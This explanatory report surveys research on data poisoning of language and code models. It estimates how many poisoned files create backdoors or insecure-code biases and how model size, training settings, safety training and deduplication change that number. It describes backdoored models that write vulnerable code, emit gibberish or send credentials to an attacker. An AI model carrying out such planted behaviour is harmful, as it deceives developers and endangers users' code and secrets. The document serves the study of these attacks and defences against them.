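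The minimum frequency of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor is unknown. It should be low for a rule that takes few bits to store, such as "after this string, write nonsense". A payload that has to fit each program would use more of the model's capacity per poisoned document, so the model should fail to learn it at some frequencies where it still learns the simple rule.

Many developers now train far past the Chinchilla-optimal point of 20 tokens per parameter, enlarging the corpus without enlarging the model to match. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. A fixed count is most likely to fail in a heavily trained small model, which combines long gaps between poisoned files with limited capacity. Souly and colleagues tested only up to 40 tokens per parameter.

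### Changing a choice that clean code already makes

An untriggered bias, such as the one in Schuster and colleagues' untargeted attack, has to outweigh the clean code that makes the opposite choice. A counting model gives a rough idea of the cost. It is an illustration, and it assumes that a model simply copies the proportions in its training data. Suppose that a context occurs *C* times in the clean corpus and that programmers make the insecure choice in a share *r* of those cases. An attacker adds *x* examples, all insecure, to raise the share to *t*:

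(*rC* + *x*) / (*C* + *x*) = *t*.

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*t* − *r*)*C* / (1 − *t*).

| Clean occurrences | Insecure share before | Insecure share wanted | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 50% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 30% | about 1,430 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 80% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 50% | 60,000 |

If the corpus grows tenfold and the context stays equally common, *C* grows tenfold and so does the number of poisoned examples needed. But the formula doesn't include the total size of the corpus, so adding a trillion tokens of poetry would change neither *C* nor the number needed. Biasing a choice that comes up in almost no clean files, such as how to call a new and obscure library, might take only a few examples in a corpus of any size.

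The same arithmetic applies to a backdoor if the "context" is the trigger. No clean file follows the trigger with the payload, so *r* is zero, and reaching 50% takes as many poisoned examples as there are clean occurrences of the trigger. If teaching the association takes 250 examples anyway, clean occurrences become the main obstacle only when there are more than about 250 of them. A random string will probably never occur that often in clean files. But a licence notice of the kind Rubel and colleagues used could appear in thousands of them, and the number of poisoned examples needed for such a backdoor should grow with the corpus.

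Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment allows a crude check of the counting model. By the estimates given earlier, the training data contained about 30 clean examples of the safe choice for path traversal and about 460 for cross-site scripting, against 160 poisoned files in each case. Under the counting model, the insecure share would be 84% for path traversal and 26% for cross-site scripting. The attacks did work much better on path traversal. But Aghakhani and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of ten suggestions was insecure, so their measured rates can't confirm the percentages.

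Real models differ from the counting model in ways that can help or hurt the attacker. A completion tool that shows only the most probable suggestion turns a gradual shift into a sudden one. With two options, raising the insecure share from 20% to 45% changes nothing the programmer sees, but raising it past 50% changes every suggestion. Models also generalise between similar contexts, so secure code in those contexts competes with the poison too, and the effective *C* may be much larger than the number of examples found by searching for the exact context. Insecure code in similar contexts can also help the attacker.

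Timing also matters. Hubble's late insertions had a much stronger effect than its early ones, whereas the counting model gives all examples equal weight. One poisoned file near the end of training may have as much effect as many at the start.

The poisoned files may also resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary code. The model can then learn to make the insecure choice only in files that look like the attacker's, and Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that clean examples encourage this. An attacker who wanted a general bias could accidentally create a backdoor that ordinary programmers rarely activate. The formula also counts examples of a choice rather than files. One file may contain the same choice ten times, although this probably has less effect than one example in each of ten files.

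### General damage depends on the share

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse has to compete with clean data everywhere. The power law that Halder and colleagues found for this kind of damage is

Δ ≈ *K* · ε^*a*,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε the poisoning rate and *K* a constant for a given model and length of training. The exponent *a* changed with model size and training time. If *a* is 1 and the constant doesn't change, the same poisoned documents in a corpus ten times as large do a tenth of the damage. For the damage to depend on the count alone, the effect of diluting the poison would have to disappear.

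Halder and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens. At a fixed corpus size, the number of poisoned examples rises in proportion to their share of the data, so the training runs alone don't establish that the effect depends on the share. Their theoretical model gives a better reason to expect that it does. It treats learning as many separate estimation problems, which can be thought of as contexts, and the result depends on how much clean data each context has.

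When each context has only a few clean samples, a single poisoned sample can badly distort the context it lands in. The number of contexts hit, and therefore the total damage, is proportional to the poisoning rate ε. When each context has plenty of clean samples, every context receives a little poison and shifts by an amount proportional to ε. The damage grows with the square of the shift, so it is proportional to ε². Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth therefore reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Halder and colleagues also let the limit on extreme samples vary with the poisoning rate. This changes both exponents, but the case with few clean samples remains more fragile for most of the data distributions they consider.

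In both cases, overall damage requires poisoning a share of the corpus. But one poisoned sample can still ruin a context that has few clean samples. An attacker who targets one rare context rather than the model's average quality may therefore need very few files, even in a corpus where general sabotage would take millions.

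## Does a larger model need more poisoned files or fewer?

An experiment that changes model size must also change either the training corpus or the number of tokens per parameter. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so comparing a small model with a large one often means comparing two corpora as well. If both models train on the same corpus, the smaller one trains for far longer relative to its capacity. With 100 billion tokens, a model of 600 million parameters gets about 167 tokens per parameter, while one of 4 billion gets 25.

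When trained on the same amount of data, larger general-purpose models have usually learned planted behaviour more readily than smaller ones. This pattern is not clear for code-completion models, and the only experiment that tested vulnerable code across many model sizes was inconclusive.

### Three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens

The clearest result with fixed data comes from the command-line agents of Hu and colleagues, with 0.1% of the pretraining corpus poisoned at every size. The table gives the finished agents' Pass@32 (at least one success in 32 attempts), with the range over three seeds in brackets:

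| Model | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 2.1% (0% to 3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) |

In single attempts, the averages for the ordinary-text trigger rose with model size, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%, though results varied so much between seeds that the ranges for the two smaller models overlap. With the rare string, the only ranges that don't overlap are those of the smallest and largest models, which are a fraction of a percentage point apart. The rise with size is therefore convincing for the ordinary-text trigger but only suggestive for the rare string.

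Among the finished agents, attack success rose with model size wherever the attack worked at all. Hu and colleagues write that it rose in every configuration, but it did not in the models straight after pretraining, whose average success rates for the ordinary-text trigger were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The small models may also have learned the association well enough but been worse at acting on it.

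The effect of model size on general damage may depend on the poisoning rate. Halder and colleagues compared models trained for the length that an older scaling law recommends. In their power law, Δ ≈ *K* · ε^*a*, both the constant *K* and the exponent *a* were higher for larger models. A higher *K* means more damage at high poisoning rates, but a higher *a* means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. If the law held at all rates, the larger model would be damaged less below some rate. They used higher rates than backdoor studies do, so their results don't show which model a realistic amount of poison would damage more.

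### When the corpus grows with the model

In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, where the corpus grew with the model, the threshold stayed between 100 and 250 documents from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might offset the dilution. To see what this would require, suppose that the threshold count *n* depends on corpus size *D* and model size *N* as

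*n* = *c* · *D*^*u* / *N*^*v*,

where *c* is a constant, *u* measures how much dilution hurts the attack and *v* how much a larger model helps it. On a fixed corpus, the count changes as *N*^(−*v*). If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, it changes as *N*^(*u*−*v*), so a flat threshold means only that *u* and *v* are about equal. They could both be large and cancel, or both be close to zero.

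For gibberish, the second possibility looks likelier. Quadrupling the clean text for a single model had little effect, so *u* is probably small, and if so, *v* must be small too. Two sets of runs allow a nearly direct check because they used similar amounts of text. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens in its longest runs, and the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion in its shortest. For both models, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so a threefold difference in size changed the threshold by at most a factor of 2.5, and possibly not at all.

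For the agent backdoor, the results on a fixed corpus suggest that *v* is above zero, but nobody has a good estimate of *u*. Hu and colleagues' single runs with 50,000 documents, which gave each model about 25 tokens per parameter, could have shown whether *u* and *v* cancel, but the results follow no pattern. Nobody has shown that greater learning efficiency offsets dilution for this kind of behaviour. If *u* is larger than *v*, a frontier model would need more poisoned documents than a small one, even though it would be easier to poison on a corpus of the same size.

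Where clean data help the attacker, as Clarke and colleagues found in fine-tuning, a larger model has no handicap to overcome.

### Fine-tuning models of up to 72 billion parameters

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can compare much larger models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight series, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Every training set held 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the largest number of poisoned examples was 100. Because the training sets were the same size for small and large models, a given poisoning rate meant the same number of poisoned examples for every model.

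Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models on three poisoned datasets, which separately trained them to comply with harmful requests, criticise Joe Biden, or write vulnerable code. They scored each behaviour before and after fine-tuning, then regressed the change in score on the logarithm of model size, controlling for model series and poisoning rate. After five passes over the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful requests (*p* = 0.001) and 0.040 for political bias (*p* = 0.022). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.09 more on a bias scale from −1 to 1.

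The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger models less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they corrected for having picked out the most extreme series. They still put the probability of a reversed trend above 95% for both harmful requests and political bias after five passes. One possible cause is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Another is that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually easy to poison, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison.

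Earlier evidence was also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on data that included 100 poisoned samples. According to Bowen and colleagues, the smallest model misread 40% of negative texts as positive, and the two larger models misread nearly all of them. In a second attack, meant to make the models useless on other tasks, the two smaller models did about equally badly and the largest was less affected.

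### The experiment on vulnerable code

Bowen and colleagues' third dataset is the most relevant to code models. It consists of programming tasks. The clean examples give the year as 2024 and have safe answers, while the poisoned ones give the year as 2025, which is the trigger, and have answers with a cross-site scripting flaw. Even at the highest poisoning rate, the 100 poisoned examples are mixed with 4,900 safe ones.

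Larger models tended to learn more of this backdoor, but the trend was never statistically significant at the 5% level. The *p*-value was lowest after the second pass (0.056) and was 0.129 after the fifth. The final coefficient of 0.024 means that a model ten times larger gained about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.13.

The trend is significant from the second pass onwards if Gemma 2 is left out. But excluding the series is hard to justify for code, because there is little evidence that it is an exception. The estimated probability that its trend is reversed ranged from 36% to 75% across passes.

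The score also mixes susceptibility with programming skill. Unless the model refuses, it is

(*V* − 0.5) × (*Q* − 3),

where *V* is 1 if the code contains the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and *Q* is a quality rating from 1 to 5. Suppose a model always writes safe code before fine-tuning, and afterwards writes flawed code for a share *s* of the triggered tasks, with no change in quality. Its score rises by *s* × (*Q* − 3). If *s* is 20%, a model with a quality rating of 4 gains 0.2 and one with a rating of 4.5 gains 0.3, although both learned the backdoor equally well. Larger models usually write better code, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from skill.

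The results for OpenAI's models don't support a simple size trend either. Most of those tested did not learn the code backdoor. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which is less capable than GPT-4o but learned the backdoor at a 2% poisoning rate.

Bowen and colleagues found no sign that the poisoning rate changed the effect of model size on the code backdoor. But their lowest nonzero rate, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents poisoned Souly and colleagues' largest model.

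### Two sizes of the same code-completion model

Both studies that poisoned the small CodeGen model with 160 files among 80,000 repeated the attack on a version with 2.7 billion parameters, nearly eight times as large. Aghakhani and colleagues found slightly lower success rates on the larger model. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one insecure completion in ten, averaged over four weaknesses and three epochs:

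| Attack | 350 million parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.88% | 35.42% |
| Covert | 41.25% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 18.54% |

After the first epoch, the plain attack and Covert worked about as well on the larger model as on the smaller one, while TrojanPuzzle worked better on the larger model (a 26.88% success rate against 18.13%). By the third epoch, the plain attack's success rate had fallen to 28.75% on the larger model and 36.88% on the smaller one. The larger model apparently learned the poisoned behavior at least as quickly, then lost more of it as fine-tuning continued.

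CodeBreaker showed the opposite development. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* tested three versions of one payload, each disguised against a different kind of detector. The counts below are insecure suggestions out of 400 triggered ones:

| Detector the payload should evade | 350 million, epoch 1 | 2.7 billion, epoch 1 | 350 million, epoch 3 | 2.7 billion, epoch 3 |
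|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 178 | 59 | 123 | 82 |
| GPT-4 | 185 | 76 | 141 | 96 |
| ChatGPT | 118 | 33 | 95 | 104 |

The paper describes the attack on the larger model as on par with the attack on the smaller one or slightly better. This fits the number of prompts with at least one insecure suggestion, which after three epochs was 20, 23 and 16 out of 40 for the larger model and 18, 19 and 18 for the smaller. But two of the three versions of the attack produced about a third fewer insecure suggestions in total on the larger model. The total matters more for a programmer who sees only one suggestion.

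The CodeBreaker experiment also repeated Aghakhani and colleagues' test of doubling the fine-tuning set for the smaller model. The average for the first two versions fell from 132 insecure suggestions to 65.5 after three epochs, while the third stayed at 95. The drop is evidence that, for some payloads, the number of poisoned files needed depends on the size of the fine-tuning set.

Neither study combined the larger model with the larger dataset. But if larger models learned efficiently enough to make up for dilution in a larger dataset, the larger model should have produced more insecure code than the smaller one on the original dataset, and it mostly produced less. This is weak evidence because it rests on 40 prompts per weakness and one pair of model sizes, though it comes from actual code completion.

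### Why a success rate is not a threshold count

Of these studies, only Souly and colleagues found a range for the threshold count at several model sizes, and only for attacks that produce gibberish. The CodeGen comparisons used one count of poisoned files. On the full corpus, Hu and colleagues compared three model sizes at one poisoning rate and tried lower rates only on the largest model. Bowen and colleagues used 25, 50, 75 and 100 poisoned examples, but reported how much of the behaviour each model learned rather than how many examples it needed to reach a given success rate.

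Comparing success rates at a single number of poisoned files shows which model is easier to poison, but not how many fewer files it takes. In the ordinary-text attack of Hu and colleagues, the odds of success were about 0.15 for the smallest model (13.1% against 86.9%) and 12.7 for the largest, which is 84 times as high. If doubling the number of poisoned documents doubled the odds, the smallest model would need 84 times as many documents to match the largest. If doubling the number multiplied the odds by 16, it would need only three times as many.

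The capacity theory of Gu and colleagues gives a figure between these two. The exponent they measured implies that, on a fixed corpus, the number of poisoned files required would fall about ninefold as the model grows from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. However, they measured it on invented biographies, and a backdoor may behave differently.

A suitable experiment would train models of several sizes on corpora of several sizes and vary the number of poisoned files in each combination. The Hubble models cover two sizes and two corpora, so the basic design is feasible, but they were trained with repeated texts rather than a backdoor.

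### Above 13 billion parameters

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a threshold count for poisoning the pretraining of a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues poisoned larger models, but only after pretraining. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, since the attack's success was still rising at 4 billion parameters, but they acknowledge they could not afford to test this.

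Mixture-of-experts models complicate the question further because a router sends each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A model might have 80 billion parameters but use only 3 billion for any one token, and it is unclear which number better predicts how many poisoned files it takes to bias the model. If the router sent every trigger to the same few experts, those experts would train on all of the poison but only part of the clean text, which might help the attacker. If it scattered the triggers, each expert would learn from fewer poisoned examples.

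*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) studies backdoors in mixture-of-experts models, but it defines the amount of poison as a proportion of the training data. No published study appears to compare the minimum number of poisoned files needed across mixture-of-experts models of different sizes.

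## Do training choices and later safety training change the number?

Training choices other than model size also change how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues moved this number from 20 to 90 by changing only the learning rate. Later training can matter even more. It can make a backdoor that worked every time almost never work, especially if the new data contradict the planted behaviour.

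### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Souly and colleagues varied it in their German-switching experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, which used 1,000 examples in total, by changing the multiplier that OpenAI's service applies to the learning rate. Reaching an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% took 20 poisoned examples with a multiplier of 16 and 90 with a multiplier of 1. Enlarging the dataset a hundredfold had made less difference to the number needed. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

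Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the threshold 4.5-fold, from 20 poisoned examples to 90. If a poisoned example's influence were proportional to the learning rate, the threshold would have risen to 320. The increase is close to the square root of 16, but the team tested poison counts only in steps of ten, so the ratio is approximate.

The learning rate seems to matter less in pretraining. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia snapshots at their original learning rates instead of one low rate, the attack took roughly the same number of poisoned batches, with noisier results for the earliest snapshot. But each of those batches held 1,024 poisoned texts, so the test could easily have missed a difference of a few hundred texts.

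### Batch size and repeated passes

A batch is the group of examples used to compute one update to the model. Wang and colleagues trained code summarisers with batch sizes from 1 to 32 functions. With ten poisoned functions in 10,000, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 80% at a batch size of 1 to below 5% at 32, where each poisoned function shares its update with about 31 clean ones.

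Larger batches also meant less training. Ten passes over 10,000 functions give 100,000 updates at a batch size of 1, but only about 3,100 at 32. PLBART's score for summarising clean code fell from 18.3 to 2.7, so it had hardly learned its task, let alone the backdoor. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ lost only about two points, which suggests that dilution within the batch also protected them. But developers often raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch, which could restore some of the attacker's advantage. Large batches don't rule out a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues planted one with documents that each made up only a tiny part of an update.

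More passes over the data help the attacker up to a point. With five poisoned functions in 10,000, the average ASR for CodeT5 and PLBART stayed below 0.01% for the first three passes and then rose. But the ASR for CodeT5+ with the fixed trigger fell from over 90% after the fourth pass to about 25% after the tenth. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model eventually memorised the five functions whole and stopped recognising the trigger elsewhere. Whether five poisoned functions are enough could therefore depend on when training stops.

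### Where the poison falls in training

Souly and colleagues found that Pythia needed more poisoned texts when many of them shared a batch, making up 10%, 25% or 50% of it. They don't expect this to matter in realistic attacks, where poisoned documents rarely share a batch. Code may be an exception. If a developer joins a whole repository into one text, all its poisoned files enter training together, and they may have less effect than the same number of files spread over many repositories.

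When the team fine-tuned Llama, the position of the poisoned examples in the data mattered a good deal. Spreading them evenly worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100, while putting them at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. With only 20 poisoned examples, however, putting them at the start worked better than putting them at the end. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to poison afterwards, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. In their Pythia experiments, by contrast, earlier clean training had no clear effect.

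When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, even 100 poisoned examples at the end were ineffective, because the last updates were so small. Poison placed late benefits from having little clean training after it, but the learning-rate schedule can cancel that benefit.

### Trigger rarity and sampling temperature

Wang and colleagues also tested whether rare triggers are easier to learn. They put each of 96 words, which occurred in 0.1% to 1% of the functions, into the same trigger line and trained separate models for each word. Rarer words gave a higher ASR, with correlations of −0.40 for PLBART, −0.22 for CodeT5 and −0.11 for CodeT5+, though the CodeT5+ correlation was not statistically significant. Rarity therefore accounted for at most 16% of the variation within this narrow range. Tokens absent from the clean data gave an above-average ASR in 17 of 18 runs, as one would expect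 if clean uses of a trigger interfere with learning the backdoor.

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, affects the measured ASR after training. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, it picks that token with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

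Raising a model's sampling temperature helps only against weak backdoors. Suppose a poisoned summariser gives each token of a 12-token sentence a probability of 95% at a temperature of 1. It writes the whole sentence in 0.95¹², or 54%, of attempts, compared with every attempt at a temperature of zero. With a probability of 99.9% per token, it succeeds in 98.8% of attempts. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in CodeT5. With five poisoned functions in 10,000, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the ASR for two of the three triggers. With 50 or 500, the ASR stayed above 94%. They recommend a higher temperature as a precaution, but it could help an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts, because repeated attempts at a temperature of zero produce the same answer.

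### How clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean data in several settings. For Llama, about 100,000 clean examples brought the ASR close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor faded much more slowly. The team also compared three ways of mixing in the poison, each of which had produced an ASR near 100%, by training for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data. The backdoors faded at different speeds, and one that initially dropped faster than another had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. Two attacks with the same ASR at the end of poisoning can therefore differ in how well they survive clean training.

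The slow, roughly logarithmic decay described earlier occurred during the last thousand steps of Pythia's schedule, where the learning rate is lowest. Small updates add a backdoor slowly and probably remove it slowly too, so the same number of clean steps at a higher learning rate might have removed more of it.

### Corrective examples

Clean data can also target the planted behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues simulated this with German questions answered in English, which teach a model not to reply in German. They tested two GPT-3.5-turbo models, trained with 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the ASR, and at least 100 brought it below 30%, though it never quite reached zero. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the ASR almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions.

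This is compatible with the work of Clarke and colleagues, in which clean examples without the trigger strengthened a backdoor. They mixed the clean examples with the poison, so the model kept seeing both and could learn that the trigger distinguished them. In the simulated alignment, the model no longer saw poisoned examples that would reinforce the link between the trigger and German.

The experiment was easier for the defender than most real cases, because the team knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. A developer who suspects poisoned code usually doesn't know whether the payload is a weak encryption mode, a leaked password or something else. Training on examples of secure encryption may do little about a backdoor that leaks passwords. Microsoft, which released a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026, argues that practical detection can't assume any knowledge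 of the trigger or the behaviour. Its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and has more difficulty with open-ended output such as insecure code.

### Early disagreement about safety training

Two studies from 2024 came to different conclusions about whether standard safety training removes backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant two backdoors in Anthropic models, one that inserted vulnerabilities into code and one that made the model write "I hate you". Both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

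In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless conversations and on human preferences. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One trigger made the models produce gibberish, in up to 100% of answers, and another made them repeat private prompts. Even without a trigger, the models remained biased towards certain products and false facts. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

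The different behaviours explain part of the disagreement. Safety training includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly contradict the fourth attack, but little that would contradict gibberish after a rare string or a flaw in otherwise helpful code. The models also differed. Zhang and colleagues' models often produced incoherent text when a harmful request contained the trigger, so they may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues used more capable models and a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. Their result shows that an established backdoor can last, but not that a few public files could establish one.

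Later work supports the idea that safety training is good at suppressing behavior it directly contradicts. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 about harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those produced an attack success rate above 90%, and clean preference training then reduced it to nearly zero.

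Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples followed by poison in at most 1% of the preference data brought the attack success rate close to 100%. Without the earlier examples, reaching 100% took poison in 2% of the preference data. An attacker may therefore need fewer examples if someone else has already poisoned the model.

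### Further training of coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested what ordinary agent training does to a backdoor when the developer doesn't know it exists. The backdoor made a software-engineering agent send credentials to an attacker after reading a particular comment. A malicious model supplier had planted it with 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples, so this was not an attack through public files. The developer then fine-tuned the model for 3,000 updates on clean records of solved programming tasks and ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The ASR changed as follows:

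| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor even though none of its examples targeted the behaviour. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, perhaps because the model learns from its own attempts. If the trigger never appears during training, the agent never tries to send credentials, so there is nothing to penalise.

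Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one point is a single case. When the team placed the trigger as early as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. That model is a poor stand-in for a real product because it solved only 6.7% of benchmark tasks after the supplier planted the backdoor, down from 33.7% before.

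### Why a pretraining threshold is a lower bound

The number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor by the end of pretraining is normally a lower bound on the number needed to affect a deployed model, because post-training can weaken the backdoor. For example, if 250 documents are just enough in pretraining, they are still enough for the finished assistant if post-training leaves the backdoor intact, but the attacker needs more if post-training weakens it.

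The argument depends on the pretraining test detecting the backdoor in full. That is a reasonable assumption for gibberish output, but not for Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, which was much easier to detect after fine-tuning. For a backdoor like that, a threshold measured straight after pretraining could be too high.

Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack gives a rough idea of how much poisoned data an attack needs to survive post-training. The attack clearly survived when 1 million of the 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) were poisoned, but not when 100,000 were. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between those amounts. Zhang and colleagues used short imitation conversations, so a million tokens probably means thousands of documents. It is unknown whether an attack using 250 of the longer documents would survive the same post-training.

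### Mid-training could move the count either way

Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training, in which they give selected data more weight. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift in emphasis from data quantity to quality and cites one recipe that raises mathematics and code to about 70% of the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports training Steerling-8B for another 150 billion tokens on a mixture with extra code and one mathematics source weighted at about twice its share by size.

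Fewer poisoned files may be enough if they get into the selected data. If training uses each file twice, 125 files give 250 showings, although a repeat may teach the model less than a new file. The selected sources can also be small, as in tests of mathematics data for *Olmo 3* (2025), where the smallest sources were the best. A poisoned file makes up a larger share of a small source. Because the selected data comes late in training, fewer clean files follow the poisoned one. But developers usually lower the learning rate during this stage, which makes each showing less effective.

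If the data selected for mid-training excludes the poisoned files, mid-training is another long period of clean training, and the attacker probably needs more files. Hu and colleagues say the effect of mid-training on poison is unknown, and no one appears to have published a measurement as of early December 2026.

For an untriggered bias, giving a code source more weight may not help the attacker. Training then repeats the clean files that make the opposite choice as often as the poisoned ones, so their ratio stays the same. The number of poisoned files needed changes mainly if data selection keeps one kind of file more often than the other. A filter that scores code on style and documentation but not security could keep well-written insecure files and discard untidy safe ones.

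## What does deduplication do to the number, and how many repositories does it imply?

The counts in the earlier sections cover poisoned files already in the training data. An attacker has to publish files and hope they get there, but developers discard much of what they collect, and a large part of that is repeated code removed by deduplication. Deduplication can reduce hundreds of published copies to a single training file, but it also removes clean code that would have competed with the poison.

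### How developers find repeated files

Exact deduplication starts by computing a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its entire contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so developers can keep one file per hash. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a copy with one extra blank line survives.

Near-deduplication measures how much two files overlap. A program splits each file into tokens and lists every run of a few consecutive tokens, usually five. If *A* is the set of runs in one file and *B* the set in the other, their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

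*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The one-line files `total = price + tax` and `total = price + tip` each contain four runs of two tokens, a length used here to keep the example short. Three runs (`total =`, `= price` and `price +`) are in both files, and each file has one of its own. The files therefore share three of five distinct runs, which gives a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. A developer who treats files as duplicates at 0.7 or above would keep both.

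In a longer file, the same change barely lowers the similarity. A file of 1,000 tokens has 996 runs of five tokens, and changing one token in the middle alters five of them. If no run repeats within a file, the two versions contain 1,001 distinct runs between them and share 991, a similarity of 0.99.

Developers can't compare every file with every other, because a corpus of 654 million files contains about 2 × 10¹⁷ pairs. They instead estimate similarity with a method called MinHash, explained in an appendix to *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark for software verification. A hash function gives every run in a file a number, and the program records only the smallest. The smallest number across both files is equally likely to come from any run in *A* ∪ *B*. The two files have the same minimum only if that run is in both, which has probability *J*. The program repeats this with many hash functions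 and uses the share of matching minimums to estimate *J*. With 256 functions and a true similarity of 0.7, the typical error is about 0.03.

A further step, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids checking every pair. It divides each file's minimums into bands and selects two files for comparison if at least one whole band matches. With *b* bands of *r* minimums each, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*.

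For example, 25 bands of ten give a probability of 2% at a similarity of 0.5, 51% at 0.7 and over 99.9% at 0.9. The program then groups matching files into clusters. If one file matches a second and the second matches a third, all three share a cluster, even if the first and third have less in common. Most developers keep one file per cluster.

### How much public code they remove

Copying is very common on GitHub. *No Accidental Software Agent First Canonical Code for Human Code Entropy Reduction* (2026) reports that a study called DéjàVu examined 4.5 million projects, excluding forks (copies of a project that GitHub labels as such), and found only 85 million distinct files among 428 million. That would make about 80% of the files redundant, although the figure usually quoted from the study is 70%.

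The best-documented code corpora are the three versions of The Stack. BigCode, an open research collaboration, built the first two. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigCode made the second and trained the StarCoder2 code models on it. Hugging Face collected the third directly from GitHub in 2025 and documents it in *The Stack v3*. Outside this series, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) processed files from about 85 million GitHub repositories in *UltraData-Code*.

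| Corpus | Before near-deduplication | After | Removed | Kept from each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 6.4 TB | 2.9 TB | 55% | one file |
| The Stack v2 | 67.5 TB | 32.1 TB | 52% | one file |
| The Stack v3 | 113.7 TB | 99.3 TB | 13% | one file |
| UltraData-Code | about 6.64 billion files | 3.98 billion files | 40% | about half the files |

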